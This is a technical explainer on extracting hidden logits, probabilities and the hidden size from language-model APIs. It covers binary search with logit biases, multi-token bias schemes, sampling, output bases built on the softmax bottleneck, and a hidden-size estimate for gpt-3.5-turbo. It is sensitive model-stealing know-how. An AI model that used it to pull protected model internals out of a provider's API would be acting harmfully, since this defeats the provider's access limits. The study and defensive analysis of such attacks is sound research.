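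One paper's conclusion advises providers who want to keep prompts secret to return only text and set the temperature to zero. This protects the distribution only if the API also refuses logit biases, because a user who can set them can recover the distribution by binary search from the top token alone.

The search has limited accuracy because the server adds the bias in finite precision. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers between 16 and 32 are about 0.000002 apart, and two biases that differ by less than this can give the same biased logit. Starting from B = 100, the search reaches that limit after about 26 queries. Chen and Gong searched to almost exactly this precision when they measured every gap in a small model with a vocabulary of 512. They used about 14,000 output tokens per prompt, or 27 for each token in the vocabulary.

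When a server stores its logits in a 16-bit format, each logit has fewer possible values, so the user can find it with fewer queries. In bfloat16, a common format, neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. A user who knows the format needs to test only biases that can separate two possible values. Chen and Gong used this to reduce the number of queries from 46–50 to 11–15 for their own task, which was to find two logits and the constant that softmax cancels.

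### Biasing many tokens at once

A query that biases one token has two possible outcomes, so it can supply at most one bit of information. If the user biases N tokens, any of them can win, and so can the reference token. The response also compares the winner with all the others. If the API returns token k, then $z_k + b_k \ge z_j + b_j$ for every other token j, and therefore

$$z_j \le z_k + b_k - b_j$$

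Carlini and colleagues use these inequalities to narrow an interval for every token's gap at once. Each interval starts as [0, B]. In each round, the user sets every token's bias to the midpoint of its interval, sends one query and uses the inequalities from the response to narrow the intervals.

Take three tokens from the toy model: "time", "hill" and "of". "Time" is the reference token and has no bias. The true gap is 3 for "hill" and 7 for "of". Suppose the user knows that both gaps are at most 10.

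| Query | Bias on "hill" | Bias on "of" | Output | Gap of "hill" | Gap of "of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | hill | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 | time | 2.5 to 5 | 5 to 10 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 7.5 | hill | 2.5 to 3.75 | 6.25 to 10 |

In the second query, "time" beats both of the other tokens, so both intervals shrink by half. In the third query, "hill" wins, so its gap is at most 3.75. It also beats "of", even though "of" has a bias 3.75 larger, so the logit of "of" must be at least 3.75 below that of "hill". The second query showed that "hill" is at least 2.5 below "time", so "of" must be at least 6.25 below "time", although no query compared them at that value.

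Three rounds of ordinary binary search on "hill" would have narrowed its interval by the same amount but left the interval for "of" unchanged. With hundreds of tokens, there are far more comparisons to combine, and a useful chain of them can involve many tokens.

Finding the best chain is a shortest-path problem. Each token is a point, and whenever token k wins, an arrow of length $b_k - b_j$ goes from k to every other token j. If a later response gives a smaller length for the same arrow, the smaller one replaces it. (The formula for this length in Carlini and colleagues' paper has the wrong token as the winner.) Each arrow means that $z_j$ is at most $z_k$ plus the arrow's length, so the length of any path from r to j is an upper limit on $z_j - z_r$. The shortest path gives the tightest limit. In the example, the direct arrow from "time" to "of" has length −5, but the route through "hill"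 has length −2.5 − 3.75 = −6.25. Shortest paths in the opposite direction, from each token to r, give the lower limits.

Some lengths are negative, but the Bellman–Ford algorithm can handle them as long as no closed loop has a negative total length. No such loop can occur here, because the true logits satisfy all the inequalities. The computation takes on the order of N³ steps. For N = 300, OpenAI's limit on biased tokens at the time, Carlini and colleagues expected it to take no longer than the API takes to respond. If the vocabulary has more than N tokens, the user splits it into batches of N and repeats the procedure for each batch.

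### Giving every token a chance to win

In the example, the largest possible gap for "of" is still 10 after three rounds. A token's largest possible gap can't shrink until that token has won at least once, because only its own wins raise the lower bound on its logit. With midpoint biases, tokens with wide intervals win much more often than those with narrow ones. Carlini and colleagues identify this as the main weakness of the method.

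The reference token is the least likely to be chosen, because its interval has no width. It is chosen only if every other token's gap is larger than the midpoint of that token's interval. If gaps are equally likely to lie in either half, the chance of this is one in four with two biased tokens but one in $2^{300}$ with 300. In practice, the user almost always sees some other token, which only halves that token's interval.

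An outcome that the user could have predicted supplies little information. The average information in a response is the entropy of its possible outcomes, which is largest when they are all equally likely. Carlini and colleagues therefore choose smaller biases. If the gap of token i lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, they set

$$b_i = l_i + (1 - c)(u_i - l_i), \qquad c = (N+1)^{-1/N}$$

The value of c follows from the probability that the reference token wins. Suppose each gap is equally likely to lie anywhere in its interval, independently of the others. Token i then fails to beat the reference token with probability c, so the reference token wins against all N tokens with probability $c^N$, which is $1/(N+1)$. When all the intervals have the same width, the other tokens share the remaining probability equally.

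For the first query in the three-token example, c is 0.577 and both biases are 4.23 instead of 5. Each of the three tokens has a one-in-three chance of winning. With biases of 5, "time" would have had a 25% chance and the other two 37.5% each. "hill" still wins, which now shows that its gap is at most 4.23 rather than 5.

That gain is small, but it grows with N. For 300 tokens, c is 0.981, so each bias lies 1.9% of the way up its interval. A token that wins must therefore have a gap in the lowest 1.9%, and a single response narrows its interval by a factor of 53, compared with a factor of 2 for a midpoint bias. As the search continues, the intervals come to differ in width and the outcomes are no longer equally likely, but they stay closer to equally likely than with midpoint biases.

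### How the three methods performed

Carlini and colleagues tested these methods alongside the ones that use logprobs, with the same measure of precision.

| Method | Bits of precision | Error of about one part in | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search, one token at a time | 7.2 | 150 | 10.0 |
| Many tokens, midpoint biases | 15.7 | 53,000 | 5.4 |
| Many tokens, balanced biases | 18.0 | 260,000 | 3.7 |

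The rows understate the improvement because they differ in precision as well as query count. Binary search gains one bit per query, so it would need about 21 queries per logit to reach 18 bits, nearly six times as many as the balanced method. At 18 bits, the balanced method is also more precise than the formula that recovers k tokens per query from logprobs, which achieved 11.5 bits in the same tests. A user who sees only the chosen token can therefore recover logits about as precisely as most purposes require, but needs roughly 15 times as many queries as the reference-token method does with five logprobs.

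Binary search is easier to run in parallel, which the table doesn't show. The searches for different tokens are independent, so a user can run them all at once and finish in about 21 rounds. In the balanced method, the biases in each query depend on the previous response, so a batch of 300 tokens at 3.7 queries per logit takes about 1,100 queries, one after another. Different batches can run in parallel, but a user with a generous rate limit may still finish sooner with binary search.

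Later papers have not reported needing fewer queries per logit. Nazir and colleagues still described one-token binary search in 2025, and Chen and Gong used it for all their relative logits in 2026. Chen and Gong sped it up on their own server by running 64 copies of a prompt with different biases in each request, but this reduces only the number of requests, not the number of tokens the model has to produce.

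In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) study what a user can learn, without any biases, from an API that lists tokens in order of probability but hides the probabilities. For a single prompt, the list shows which of two logits is larger but not by how much. They find that rankings still contain enough information to approximate the softmax matrix, though only coarsely, and that an API can prevent this by showing a short enough list.

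### How few queries could be enough

Carlini and colleagues also derived a lower limit on the number of queries, by comparing the information the user needs with the most that a response can supply. They assume that the logits are independent of one another and that each is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width B. Dividing this range into steps of size ε gives B/ε possible positions, so identifying the right one takes $\log_2(B/\varepsilon)$ bits. A response names one of about N tokens and so supplies at most $\log_2 N$ bits. The number of queries per logit must therefore be at least

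$$\frac{\log_2(B/\varepsilon)}{\log_2 N}$$

For 18 bits of precision, take ε = $2^{-18}$. With B = 100, the user needs 6.6 + 18 = 24.6 bits per logit. With N = 300, each response supplies at most 8.2 bits, so the lower limit is 3.0 queries per logit. The balanced method uses 3.7, only about a quarter more. If the API allowed biases on every token in a 100,000-token vocabulary, each response could supply up to 16.6 bits, and the limit would fall to 1.5 queries per logit.

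Chen and Gong apply the same kind of counting to finding two exact logits and the server's tie-breaking rule. There are about $2^{46}$ possible answers and each response has two possible outcomes, so no procedure can always succeed with fewer than 46 queries. Their procedure takes at most 50 once the user has chosen the two tokens.

The limit of 3.0 queries depends on assumptions that real logits do not satisfy. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that most logits probably cluster around a single peak. A user who knows the shape of the cluster needs less information to locate each logit. For example, if the logits followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, each would take about 21.0 bits instead of 24.6, and the limit would fall to 2.6 queries. The user would also have to choose biases that exploit the shape, for instance by starting near the middle of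 the cluster. Carlini and colleagues leave such methods to future work.

The logits aren't independent either, because all v of them come from only d hidden values. This doesn't help with the first prompt, when the user doesn't yet know how the logits depend on one another. But after collecting an output basis, the user can search for the logits of about d tokens and calculate the rest, which reduces the number of queries far below the limit.

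The 3.7 and the 3.0 may also not be comparable. The limit of 3.0 is for an absolute error of $2^{-18}$, but Carlini and colleagues do not say whether their measured bits refer to absolute error or to error relative to the size of the logit. If the error is relative, 18 bits of agreement on a logit of around 16 means an absolute error of $2^{-14}$, for which the limit is 2.5. All of these corrections lower the limit, so the balanced method may be further from the best possible one than a comparison with 3.0 suggests.

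### Estimating probabilities by sampling alone

If an API returns only text and accepts no bias, the user can only count how often each token comes first in n responses at temperature 1. If a token has probability p, the fraction of responses that begin with it has an average of p and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing the standard deviation by p gives the typical relative error, which we can call s:

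$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{1-p}{p\,s^2}$$

For a rare token, 1 − p is almost 1, so the user must sample until the token has appeared about $1/s^2$ times to get a relative error of $s$. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 appearances, which takes about 100 million samples for a one-in-a-million token.

| Probability of the token | Samples for 10% error | Samples for 1% error |
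|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 990,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 100 million |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 10 billion |

Binary search with B = 100 takes 10 queries per token for an error of 10% and 14 for an error of 1%, whatever the token's probability. The figures for sampling are optimistic because about a third of the estimates will be off by more than one standard deviation. Getting within 10% in 95 cases out of 100 takes nearly four times as many samples.

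One set of samples can be used to estimate every token's probability, whereas binary search needs new queries for each token. For a vocabulary of 100,000, binary search takes a million queries to estimate every probability to within 10%. A million samples give the same accuracy only for tokens with a probability of at least one in 10,000. At most 10,000 tokens can be that likely, because the probabilities add up to 1, so the other 90,000 or more will have larger errors. Sampling is a reasonable choice for someone who wants only the likely tokens.

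If a token never appears in n samples, the user learns only that its probability is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After a million samples, the upper limit is about three in a million, but the true probability could be a thousand times smaller.

Recovery is difficult here because the API accepts no logit bias, not because its output is random. If an API returns random samples but accepts a bias, the user can raise the logit of a one-in-a-million token by 13.8, so that it appears in about half of the responses. The user then counts its appearances and corrects the odds for the bias. With $n$ samples, the relative error of the odds is about $2/\sqrt{n}$, so 400 samples are enough for an error of 10%. Morris and colleagues propose returning samples instead of the argmax as a defence, but this calculation suggests that it offers little protection while the API still accepts biases.

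Without a bias, the user may still be able to raise the temperature. Carlini and colleagues mention temperature as another setting that could leak logits, but do not work out a method. A simple one uses the ratio between two counts. At temperature T, the ratio of a token's probability to that of the reference token is $e^{-g_i/T}$, so the user can estimate the gap as

$$g_i \approx T \log (n_r / n_i)$$

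where $n_r$ and $n_i$ are the numbers of times the two tokens appear. In the toy model, "of" appears once in about 1,300 samples at temperature 1 but once in 58 at temperature 2. The formula doubles any error in the logarithm, so the user needs more appearances than before. Even so, estimating the ratio to within 10% takes about 24,000 samples instead of 130,000. The saving may be smaller with a real vocabulary, because a higher temperature also raises thousands of other unlikely tokens, which then take up most of the samples.

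## How the hidden size reduces the number of values to read

The methods so far measure each token's logit separately, so the number of measurements grows with the vocabulary. Many of these measurements are redundant, because the model computes all v logits from the d numbers in its hidden vector. Once a user has recovered about d full outputs, they need to read only about d values from each later output and can calculate the rest. For a model with v = 100,000 and d = 4,096, that is about 4% of the values.

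### Why the logits occupy only d dimensions

The equation z = Wh gives each logit as a token's row of W multiplied by h. The limit is easier to see from the columns of W. Call them $c_1, \dots, c_d$. Each column is a list of v numbers, one for every token, and

$$z = h_1 c_1 + h_2 c_2 + \dots + h_d c_d$$

The prompt changes only the d multipliers, so every set of logits the model can produce is a weighted sum of the same d columns. These sums span at most d of the v dimensions, and fewer if some columns are weighted sums of others. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

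To see it in the toy model, change the row for "of" from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and keep the other four. For any hidden vector, the logits are now

| Token | Row of W | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| time | (2, 1) | 2h₁ + h₂ |
| midnight | (1, 1) | h₁ + h₂ |
| hill | (1, 0) | h₁ |
| Tuesday | (0, 1) | h₂ |
| of | (0, 0) | 0 |

For every prompt, the logit of "midnight" equals the logit of "hill" plus the logit of "Tuesday", the logit of "time" equals the logit of "midnight" plus the logit of "hill", and the logit of "of" is zero. Anyone who knows these three rules can calculate all five logits from those of "hill" and "Tuesday". *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) describes the limit as a set of v − d linear equations that every output satisfies. With v = 100,000 and d = 4,096, there are 95,904 such equations.

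Some models also add a fixed number to each token's logit after the multiplication. These numbers act like one more column of W with a multiplier that is always 1, so the logits can occupy d + 1 dimensions.

### The same limit for probabilities

An API's logprobs are enough to use this structure. Write $w_i$ for the row of token i. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of token i and the reference token r is

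$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_r} = z_i - z_r = (w_i - w_r)\cdot h$$

The right-hand side is again a fixed row of d numbers multiplied by h. Like the logits, the log-ratios therefore come from a matrix with d columns, and the same argument limits them to d dimensions.

Finlayson and colleagues reach this result differently. They treat probability distributions as vectors, where adding two distributions means multiplying them token by token and rescaling the products to sum to 1. Multiplying a distribution by a number x means raising each probability to the power x and rescaling. A weighted sum of log-ratios is therefore the same as a rescaled product of powers of probabilities. Under these definitions, softmax is a linear function, and a linear function cannot increase the number of dimensions.

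The limit does not apply to the probabilities themselves under ordinary addition. In the toy model, each probability is proportional to the exponential of a different combination of h₁ and h₂, and no fixed weighted sum of the five is zero for every prompt. A user therefore usually cannot write a new output as a weighted average of earlier probabilities. Logprobs exceed the limit by at most one dimension, which can come from their shared term, log D, because it varies from prompt to prompt.

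### Rebuilding an output from a few readings

The procedure has a slow first step, which the user carries out once, and four quick steps for each new prompt.

1. Recover the full outputs for d different prompts, using any of the earlier methods. Write each one as a column of log-ratios. If a column is a weighted sum of the others, replace it. These columns are the output basis.
2. Send the new prompt without a bias and note its most likely token, r. Subtract the entry for r from every entry in each basis column, so that the basis uses the same reference token.
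3. Read the log-ratios of d other tokens in the new output.
4. Find the d coefficients $x_1, \dots, x_d$ for which the weighted sum of the basis columns matches all d readings.
5. Use the same coefficients to calculate the log-ratios of all the other tokens, and apply softmax.

Suppose a user of the toy model has recovered two outputs, which come from the hidden vectors (2, 1) and (1, 0). The user sees neither vector. A new prompt produces the hidden vector (2, −1), and the most likely token is "time". The table gives the log-ratios with "time" as the reference.

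| Token | Basis output 1 | Basis output 2 | New output | How the user gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| time | 0 | 0 | 0 | reference token |
| hill | −3 | −1 | −1 | reading |
| Tuesday | −4 | −2 | −4 | reading |
| midnight | −2 | −1 | −2 | calculation |
| of | −5 | −2 | −3 | calculation |

The readings for "hill" and "Tuesday" give two equations:

$$-3x_1 - x_2 = -1, \qquad -4x_1 - 2x_2 = -4$$

Their solution is $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = 4$. For "midnight", the user calculates (−1)(−2) + 4(−1) = −2, and for "of" (−1)(−5) + 4(−2) = −3. Softmax then gives 0.636 for "time", 0.234 for "hill", 0.086 for "midnight", 0.032 for "of" and 0.012 for "Tuesday". These are the same probabilities the model computes from the logits 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1.

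The method works because the hidden vectors combine in the same way as the outputs. In the example, the hidden vector (2, −1) is −1 times (2, 1) plus 4 times (1, 0). In general, let M be the matrix with rows $w_i - w_r$, and let H be the d-by-d matrix whose columns are the hidden vectors of the basis prompts. The basis is the product MH. If the columns of H are independent, exactly one x satisfies Hx = h, where h is the hidden vector of the new prompt. Multiplying the basis by x gives MHx = Mh, which is the vector of log-ratios for the new output. The user does not need to know M, H or h.

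Carlini and colleagues prove that outputs alone determine W only up to multiplication by an unknown d-by-d matrix. This matrix doesn't matter here, because the coefficients cancel it out.

Some choices of tokens give equations without a unique solution. If the user had read "Tuesday" and "midnight", both equations would have contained the same information, because every "Tuesday" entry in the basis is twice the corresponding "midnight" entry. Reading somewhat more than d tokens is therefore safer in practice.

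Any prompts can supply the basis, even strings like "Once upon a hill hill hill", as long as their hidden vectors are linearly independent. The basis depends only on the softmax matrix, so it remains valid after many changes to the service. If the provider rewrites its hidden instructions, or retrains other parts of the model without changing the softmax matrix, the outputs change but stay in the same space. Changing the temperature also keeps them in that space, because it only multiplies all the log-ratios by the same factor. If the provider retrains the softmax matrix, the user has to collect a new basis.

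With v = 100,000, k = 5 and d = 4,096, using a basis cuts the reference-token method's queries per output from 25,000 to 1,024. Finlayson and colleagues estimate about 800, which is close to d/k and so assumes five new tokens per query instead of four. The reduction depends on the ratio of v to d. For Pythia-70m, a small open model, they estimate a factor of 100. The number of queries falls in the same proportion for a user who sees only the chosen token.

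### Why d log-ratios need d + 1 probabilities

In the example, the user needed the probabilities of three tokens, "time", "hill" and "Tuesday", to get two log-ratios. One probability is always the reference, so d log-ratios take d + 1 probabilities, the number Nazir and colleagues give. Finlayson and colleagues say in an appendix that the first d probabilities give d log-ratios, but d probabilities give only d − 1, which leaves the linear system one equation short.

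The whole distribution must add up to 1, which gives one more equation besides those from the d probabilities. But this equation is not linear, and it can have two solutions. Suppose the user of the toy model knows only that "hill" has a probability of 0.234 and "Tuesday" has a probability of 0.0117. Both the true distribution and the one from the hidden vector (−1.16, −4.16) fit these values. In the second distribution, "of" has a probability of 0.75 and "time" only 0.001. The user can tell which distribution is the true one by reading one more value.

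The missing probability requires no extra queries with the reference-token method, because every response already includes the most likely token. The user needs one more query only when the API returns a single logprob.

### How close the procedure is to the minimum

Suppose a user wants N outputs from the same model, where N is larger than d. Together they form a table with v rows and N columns, and the rank theorem says that its rank is at most d. The procedure reads all v values in d of the columns and d values in each of the other N − d. The total is

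$$dv + d(N - d) = d(v + N - d)$$

This count equals the number of free parameters in a v-by-N table of rank d. Any such table is the product of a v-by-d matrix and a d-by-N matrix, which together have dv + dN entries. Inserting an invertible d-by-d matrix and its inverse between these two factors leaves the product unchanged, so d² of the parameters are redundant and d(v + N − d) remain. If we count log-ratios instead of logits, the reference token's row is always zero, so v becomes v − 1 in both counts and they remain equal.

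For ten outputs of the toy model, the number of values to read is 2 × (5 + 10 − 2) = 26 instead of 50. For 100,000 outputs of a model with v = 100,000 and d = 4,096, it is about 800 million instead of 10 billion. As N grows, the values read for the basis become a smaller share of the total, and the fraction of all values that must be read approaches d/v, which is 4.1% for the larger model.

With fewer readings than free parameters, infinitely many tables of rank d would fit the data. A user could choose different entries to read, for example by reading more of the partial columns instead of completing any column, but could not reduce the total for tables in general. To use fewer readings, the user needs to know something else about the model.

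Nearly all current models rescale the hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer, so it lies on a sphere, and the linear map W turns the sphere into an ellipsoid. Each output therefore satisfies one quadratic equation in addition to the linear ones. This equation could replace at most one of the d readings, and learning the ellipsoid would take far more work than it saves. An ellipsoid in d dimensions has at least d(d + 1)/2 coefficients, which is about 8.4 million for d = 4,096, and each output gives only one equation. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, fitted the ellipsoid of a model with d = 64. They calculate that the number of queries grows roughly as d³ log d and the computing time as d⁶, and they consider the method infeasible for production models.

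The hidden vectors may also occupy a small, curved part of their space. Khilar built a toy model with d = 64 in which a nonlinear layer produces every hidden vector from only eight numbers. The outputs spanned 40 dimensions, so the linear procedure would need 40 readings per output. Within small neighbourhoods of the data, however, the outputs varied in only seven or eight directions. A user who knew the shape of the curved surface could in principle need far fewer than 40 readings. Nobody has yet shown how to learn such a surface for a real language model efficiently enough to make this worthwhile.

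### Two cases that need no basis

If the user already has the softmax matrix, there is no need to collect d outputs. This is the situation when a company serves an open model, or a version of one that it has retrained without changing the last layer. The user knows the rows $w_i$ and can solve for the hidden vector directly from

$$(w_i - w_r)\cdot h = z_i - z_r$$

for d tokens. In the toy model, "hill" gives −h₁ − h₂ = −1 and "Tuesday" gives −2h₁ = −4, so h is (2, −1). Multiplying h by W gives every logit, and the very first output costs only d readings.

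Nazir and colleagues use a similar calculation to apply a prompt inverter trained on Llama 2 7B to the outputs of a model with a different vocabulary. They took the logprobs of the tokens that both models share and looked for the Llama 2 hidden vector that came closest to reproducing them. Llama 2 shares 24,184 tokens with Mistral and 9,651 with Llama 3. Both numbers exceed its hidden size of 4,096, so there are enough equations to solve for the vector. The result is only an approximation, because the other model's outputs do not lie in the d-dimensional space of Llama 2's outputs. The inverter performed much worse on Mistral than an inverter that used only text. Their printed equation also sets the logits, Wh, equal to the logprobs, although the two differ by an unknown constant. Recovering exact values requires using log-ratios or solving for the constant as well.

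The other case is a use that needs only the information in the hidden vector, not the probabilities of individual tokens. Nazir and colleagues prove that the log-ratios of any d fixed tokens equal the hidden vector multiplied by a d-by-d matrix. If this matrix is invertible, those d numbers contain the same information as the full output, in different coordinates. A program that learns from examples can use these coordinates without knowing the matrix, as long as it always receives the log-ratios of the same tokens.

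Morris and colleagues had to cut each full distribution into 42 pieces of 768 numbers to fit their earlier inverter. Nazir and colleagues replaced these pieces with a single short vector for each position. The inverter did worse with the first d tokens in the vocabulary, probably because some of those have nearly dependent rows in W, so they chose the vector's d + 100 tokens at random. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that one output would take about 4,600 logprobs instead of 100,277. A user could therefore read 21 successive positions with fewer logprobs than one full output requires. The short vectors also made training practical. Two million examples with 16 positions each took up more than 500 gigabytes, and the full distributions would have taken nearly eight times as much.

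A full output and its d log-ratios are equivalent in theory, but a network may learn more easily from one than the other. On the chat version of Llama 2, the inverter that used log-ratios from a single position recovered 24.3% of the prompts exactly, compared with 17.0% for the earlier design. Nazir and colleagues suggest that this is because log-ratios, unlike probabilities, are a linear function of the hidden vector.

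This shortcut works for prompt inversion and for testing whether two outputs are the same. Computing the entropy, the probability of a particular unread token or soft labels for training another model still requires a basis or the softmax matrix.

### Finding d

Providers of closed models rarely publish d, but a user can find it while collecting the basis. Each new output usually raises the rank of the table by one until the rank reaches d. After that, every new output is a weighted sum of earlier ones, so the rank stays at d.

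Carlini and colleagues state that the table of logits is the product of W and a matrix whose columns are the hidden vectors, so the table's rank is at most d. It equals d if both matrices have rank d.

Rounding errors make every output slightly independent of the others, so a strict test would count each new output as independent. The standard remedy is the singular value decomposition, which splits a table into a sum of simple patterns ordered by size. The singular values measure these sizes. In exact arithmetic, a table of rank d has exactly d nonzero singular values. With rounding, the rest are tiny instead of zero, and a sharp drop separates them from the first d.

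The three toy outputs in the reconstruction example have singular values of 9.58, 1.47 and 0, so they occupy two dimensions. If the API rounded its logprobs to three decimals, the third value could rise to a few thousandths, but it would still be hundreds of times smaller than the second.

Carlini and colleagues divide each singular value by the next and take the position of the largest ratio as d. The drop in singular values appears only if the user collects more than d outputs. When Carlini and colleagues tested Pythia-1.4B, which has a hidden size of 2,048, all the singular values were substantial until the number of outputs passed 2,048. Finlayson and colleagues recommend collecting about 1,000 more outputs than d.

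Finding d takes fewer readings than building a basis, because the table doesn't need all v rows. Slightly more than d tokens are enough, as long as the user reads the same tokens in every output. For d = 4,096 and v = 100,000, 5,000 tokens in each of 5,000 outputs is 25 million readings, while building a basis takes about 410 million.

In early 2024, Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open models.

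| Model | Published hidden size | Size found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

The result for GPT-2 Small reflects the model itself, not a failure of the method. Carlini and colleagues collected its hidden vectors for 10,000 queries and found that they spanned only 757 dimensions. When they repeated the computation in 64-bit precision, they found all 768, but about a dozen were much weaker than the rest. Khilar reproduced the effect by confining a toy model's hidden vectors to fewer dimensions, and the procedure then returned the smaller number. The drop therefore shows how many dimensions the outputs occupy at the available precision, which can be fewer than the published hidden size. Rebuilding outputs to that same precision requires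 only the smaller number of dimensions.

The drop is visible even in noisy data. Khilar added random errors to the logits of a toy model with d = 64 and a typical logit size of about 1. With errors of about 0.01, the 64th singular value was 248 times the 65th. With errors as large as the logits, the ratio was still 2.6, and the procedure still returned 64. But the error in the recovered softmax matrix grew in proportion to the noise, so a correct d does not guarantee accurate outputs.

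A related test can show whether a model rescales its hidden vectors with LayerNorm, a common method, or RMSNorm, the main alternative. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the vector's entries, which removes one dimension, but a constant that the model adds afterwards usually restores it. Subtracting the average output from every output cancels this constant, so the rank falls to d − 1. With RMSNorm, the rank stays at d. Carlini and colleagues saw the expected pattern in GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA, and concluded that OpenAI's ada and babbage models used LayerNorm.

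### The gpt-3.5-turbo estimate

Closed models usually have no published hidden size to compare with, but OpenAI confirmed the sizes of five models for Carlini and colleagues. Three of the sizes were 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. OpenAI asked them not to publish the other two, which belong to versions of gpt-3.5-turbo.

In February 2024, Finlayson and colleagues independently studied another version of gpt-3.5-turbo. They first checked their procedure on Pythia models with hidden sizes from 512 to 1,024, and each time the singular values dropped exactly at the model's hidden size. They then collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from OpenAI's API, and the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650.

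They nevertheless guess that the hidden size is 4,096. They argue that hidden sizes are traditionally powers of two and that faulty outputs can only make the hidden size look larger. If 504 of the outputs had been corrupted, a model with a hidden size of 4,096 would appear to have one of 4,600. OpenAI's API sometimes gave different answers to the same query, so faulty outputs were a real possibility.

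The measurement gives little support to 4,096 over other values below 4,650. Many models have hidden sizes that are not powers of two, including Babbage-002 (1,536) and two of the first LLaMA models (5,120 and 6,656). A hidden size of 4,608, which is 36 × 128, lies inside the measured interval and would explain the result with almost no corrupted outputs. GPT-2 Small also shows that the number of visible dimensions can be smaller than the hidden size, so 4,650 is not a strict upper limit. The uncertainty matters more to someone guessing at the model's design than to someone recovering its outputs. A user who collected 4,650 independent outputs would cover every dimension that showed up in the data, and would need only about 14% more outputs than if d were 4,096.

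### Low rank across longer continuations

The coefficients in the reconstruction apply to only one position. Suppose a user has expressed the output after "Once upon a" as a weighted sum of basis outputs. When the model adds "time", it computes a new hidden vector. The rank theorem doesn't relate the coefficients at the two positions, so the user has to read d more token values and solve for new coefficients.

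Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, looked for such a connection. They built a table in which each row is the beginning of a text, and each column pairs a possible continuation with a token that might follow it. Each entry is the token's logit minus the average logit, given the beginning followed by the continuation. If this table had a low rank, a single set of coefficients would work for many continuations.

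The softmax matrix limits the rank to the hidden size d for one continuation, but each further continuation can add up to d more. With 100 continuations and d = 4,096, the rank could be as high as 409,600. This bound doesn't guarantee a low rank, so Golowich and colleagues had to measure the rank. They used up to 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 continuations, and kept only 50 likely tokens for each continuation because the complete table would have been too large to store.

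The singular values declined gradually, with the i-th one roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, and showed no sharp drop that would reveal d. For OLMo-7b, an open model, α was about 0.54. If α is above 1/2, a fixed rank is enough for any chosen relative error however large the table becomes, but if α is below 1/2, the necessary rank grows with the table. Before training, the smaller OLMo-1b had an α of about 0.37. This structure therefore comes from what the model learns, whereas the limit of d dimensions holds even for random weights.

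Golowich and colleagues then used the structure to generate text. They expressed a target prompt as a weighted sum of other prompts, and at each step they combined the other prompts' logits with the same weights to choose the next token. This produced coherent continuations related to the target, even when the other prompts were random strings of tokens. Weights calculated from the first position alone, as in the basis method, predicted the first token well but later ones much worse. To find weights that also worked for later tokens, they had to query the model on the target prompt followed by many different continuations. They suggest that a different model could supply the weights but did not test this.

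The approximation improves very slowly as the rank increases. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found that the average error in the logits of OLMo2-1b fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires increasing the rank about 1,000-fold. They also prove that an algorithm can learn a close copy of a model from a manageable number of full outputs, but the proof requires the error to fall much faster than they measured.

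A user could use this approximate structure to roughly predict the outputs at later positions, but each prediction would require the full outputs of many other prompts with the same continuation attached. Reading the values of about d tokens at each position and using the output basis usually takes less work, and it gives the exact distribution apart from rounding.

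## How recovery goes wrong and how to check it

The methods so far assume that the permitted bias is large enough, the API reports exact values, the same query always gets the same answer, and the softmax matrix never changes. Any of these assumptions can fail. Some failures are obvious at once, but others produce a plausible distribution with wrong numbers.

### Tokens that never appear

A bias can't close a gap larger than the maximum bias the API accepts. Suppose the toy model's API returns the top two logprobs and accepts biases up to 4.5. The logit of "of" is 7 below that of "time", so the largest bias still leaves it 2.5 below. "Midnight" is only 2 below "time", so the API still returns "time" and "midnight".

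With logprobs, the user can see that the raised token is missing, but a binary search fails without warning. The API returns "time" at every step, so the search keeps raising its lower limit and ends just below 4.5, which looks like an ordinary gap. The user should reject the estimate for any token that the API never returned.

The user can fix this by lowering the tokens in between. If the user raises "of" by 4.5 and lowers "midnight" by 4.5, the API lists "time" and "of", with the logprob of "of" 2.5 below that of "time". Subtracting the bias gives the true difference, −2.5 − 4.5 = −7. If the API returns only the chosen token, the user must also lower the reference token, "time". Lowering "time" by 2.9 and "midnight" by 4.5 keeps "time" narrowly ahead of "hill". The output then switches to "of" when its bias reaches 4.1, so the gap is 4.1 + 2.9 = 7.

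This works only if the API lets the user bias enough tokens at once, and it can at most double the range of the bias. With OpenAI's bias limit of 100, failing to recover the tokens that remain out of reach is usually harmless. A token whose logit is more than 100 below the top token's has a probability of less than 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so a user who wants probabilities can enter zero. Zero won't work for computing an output basis, which requires log-ratios, because zero has no logarithm. In that case the user should choose a prompt that puts the token within reach, or leave the token out.

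### Rounded values

The API may round the logprobs it returns, which limits the precision of every recovered difference. The model may also round the logits before softmax by storing them in a 16-bit format. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers are 0.008 apart for logits between 1 and 2, 0.031 between 4 and 8, and 0.125 between 16 and 32.

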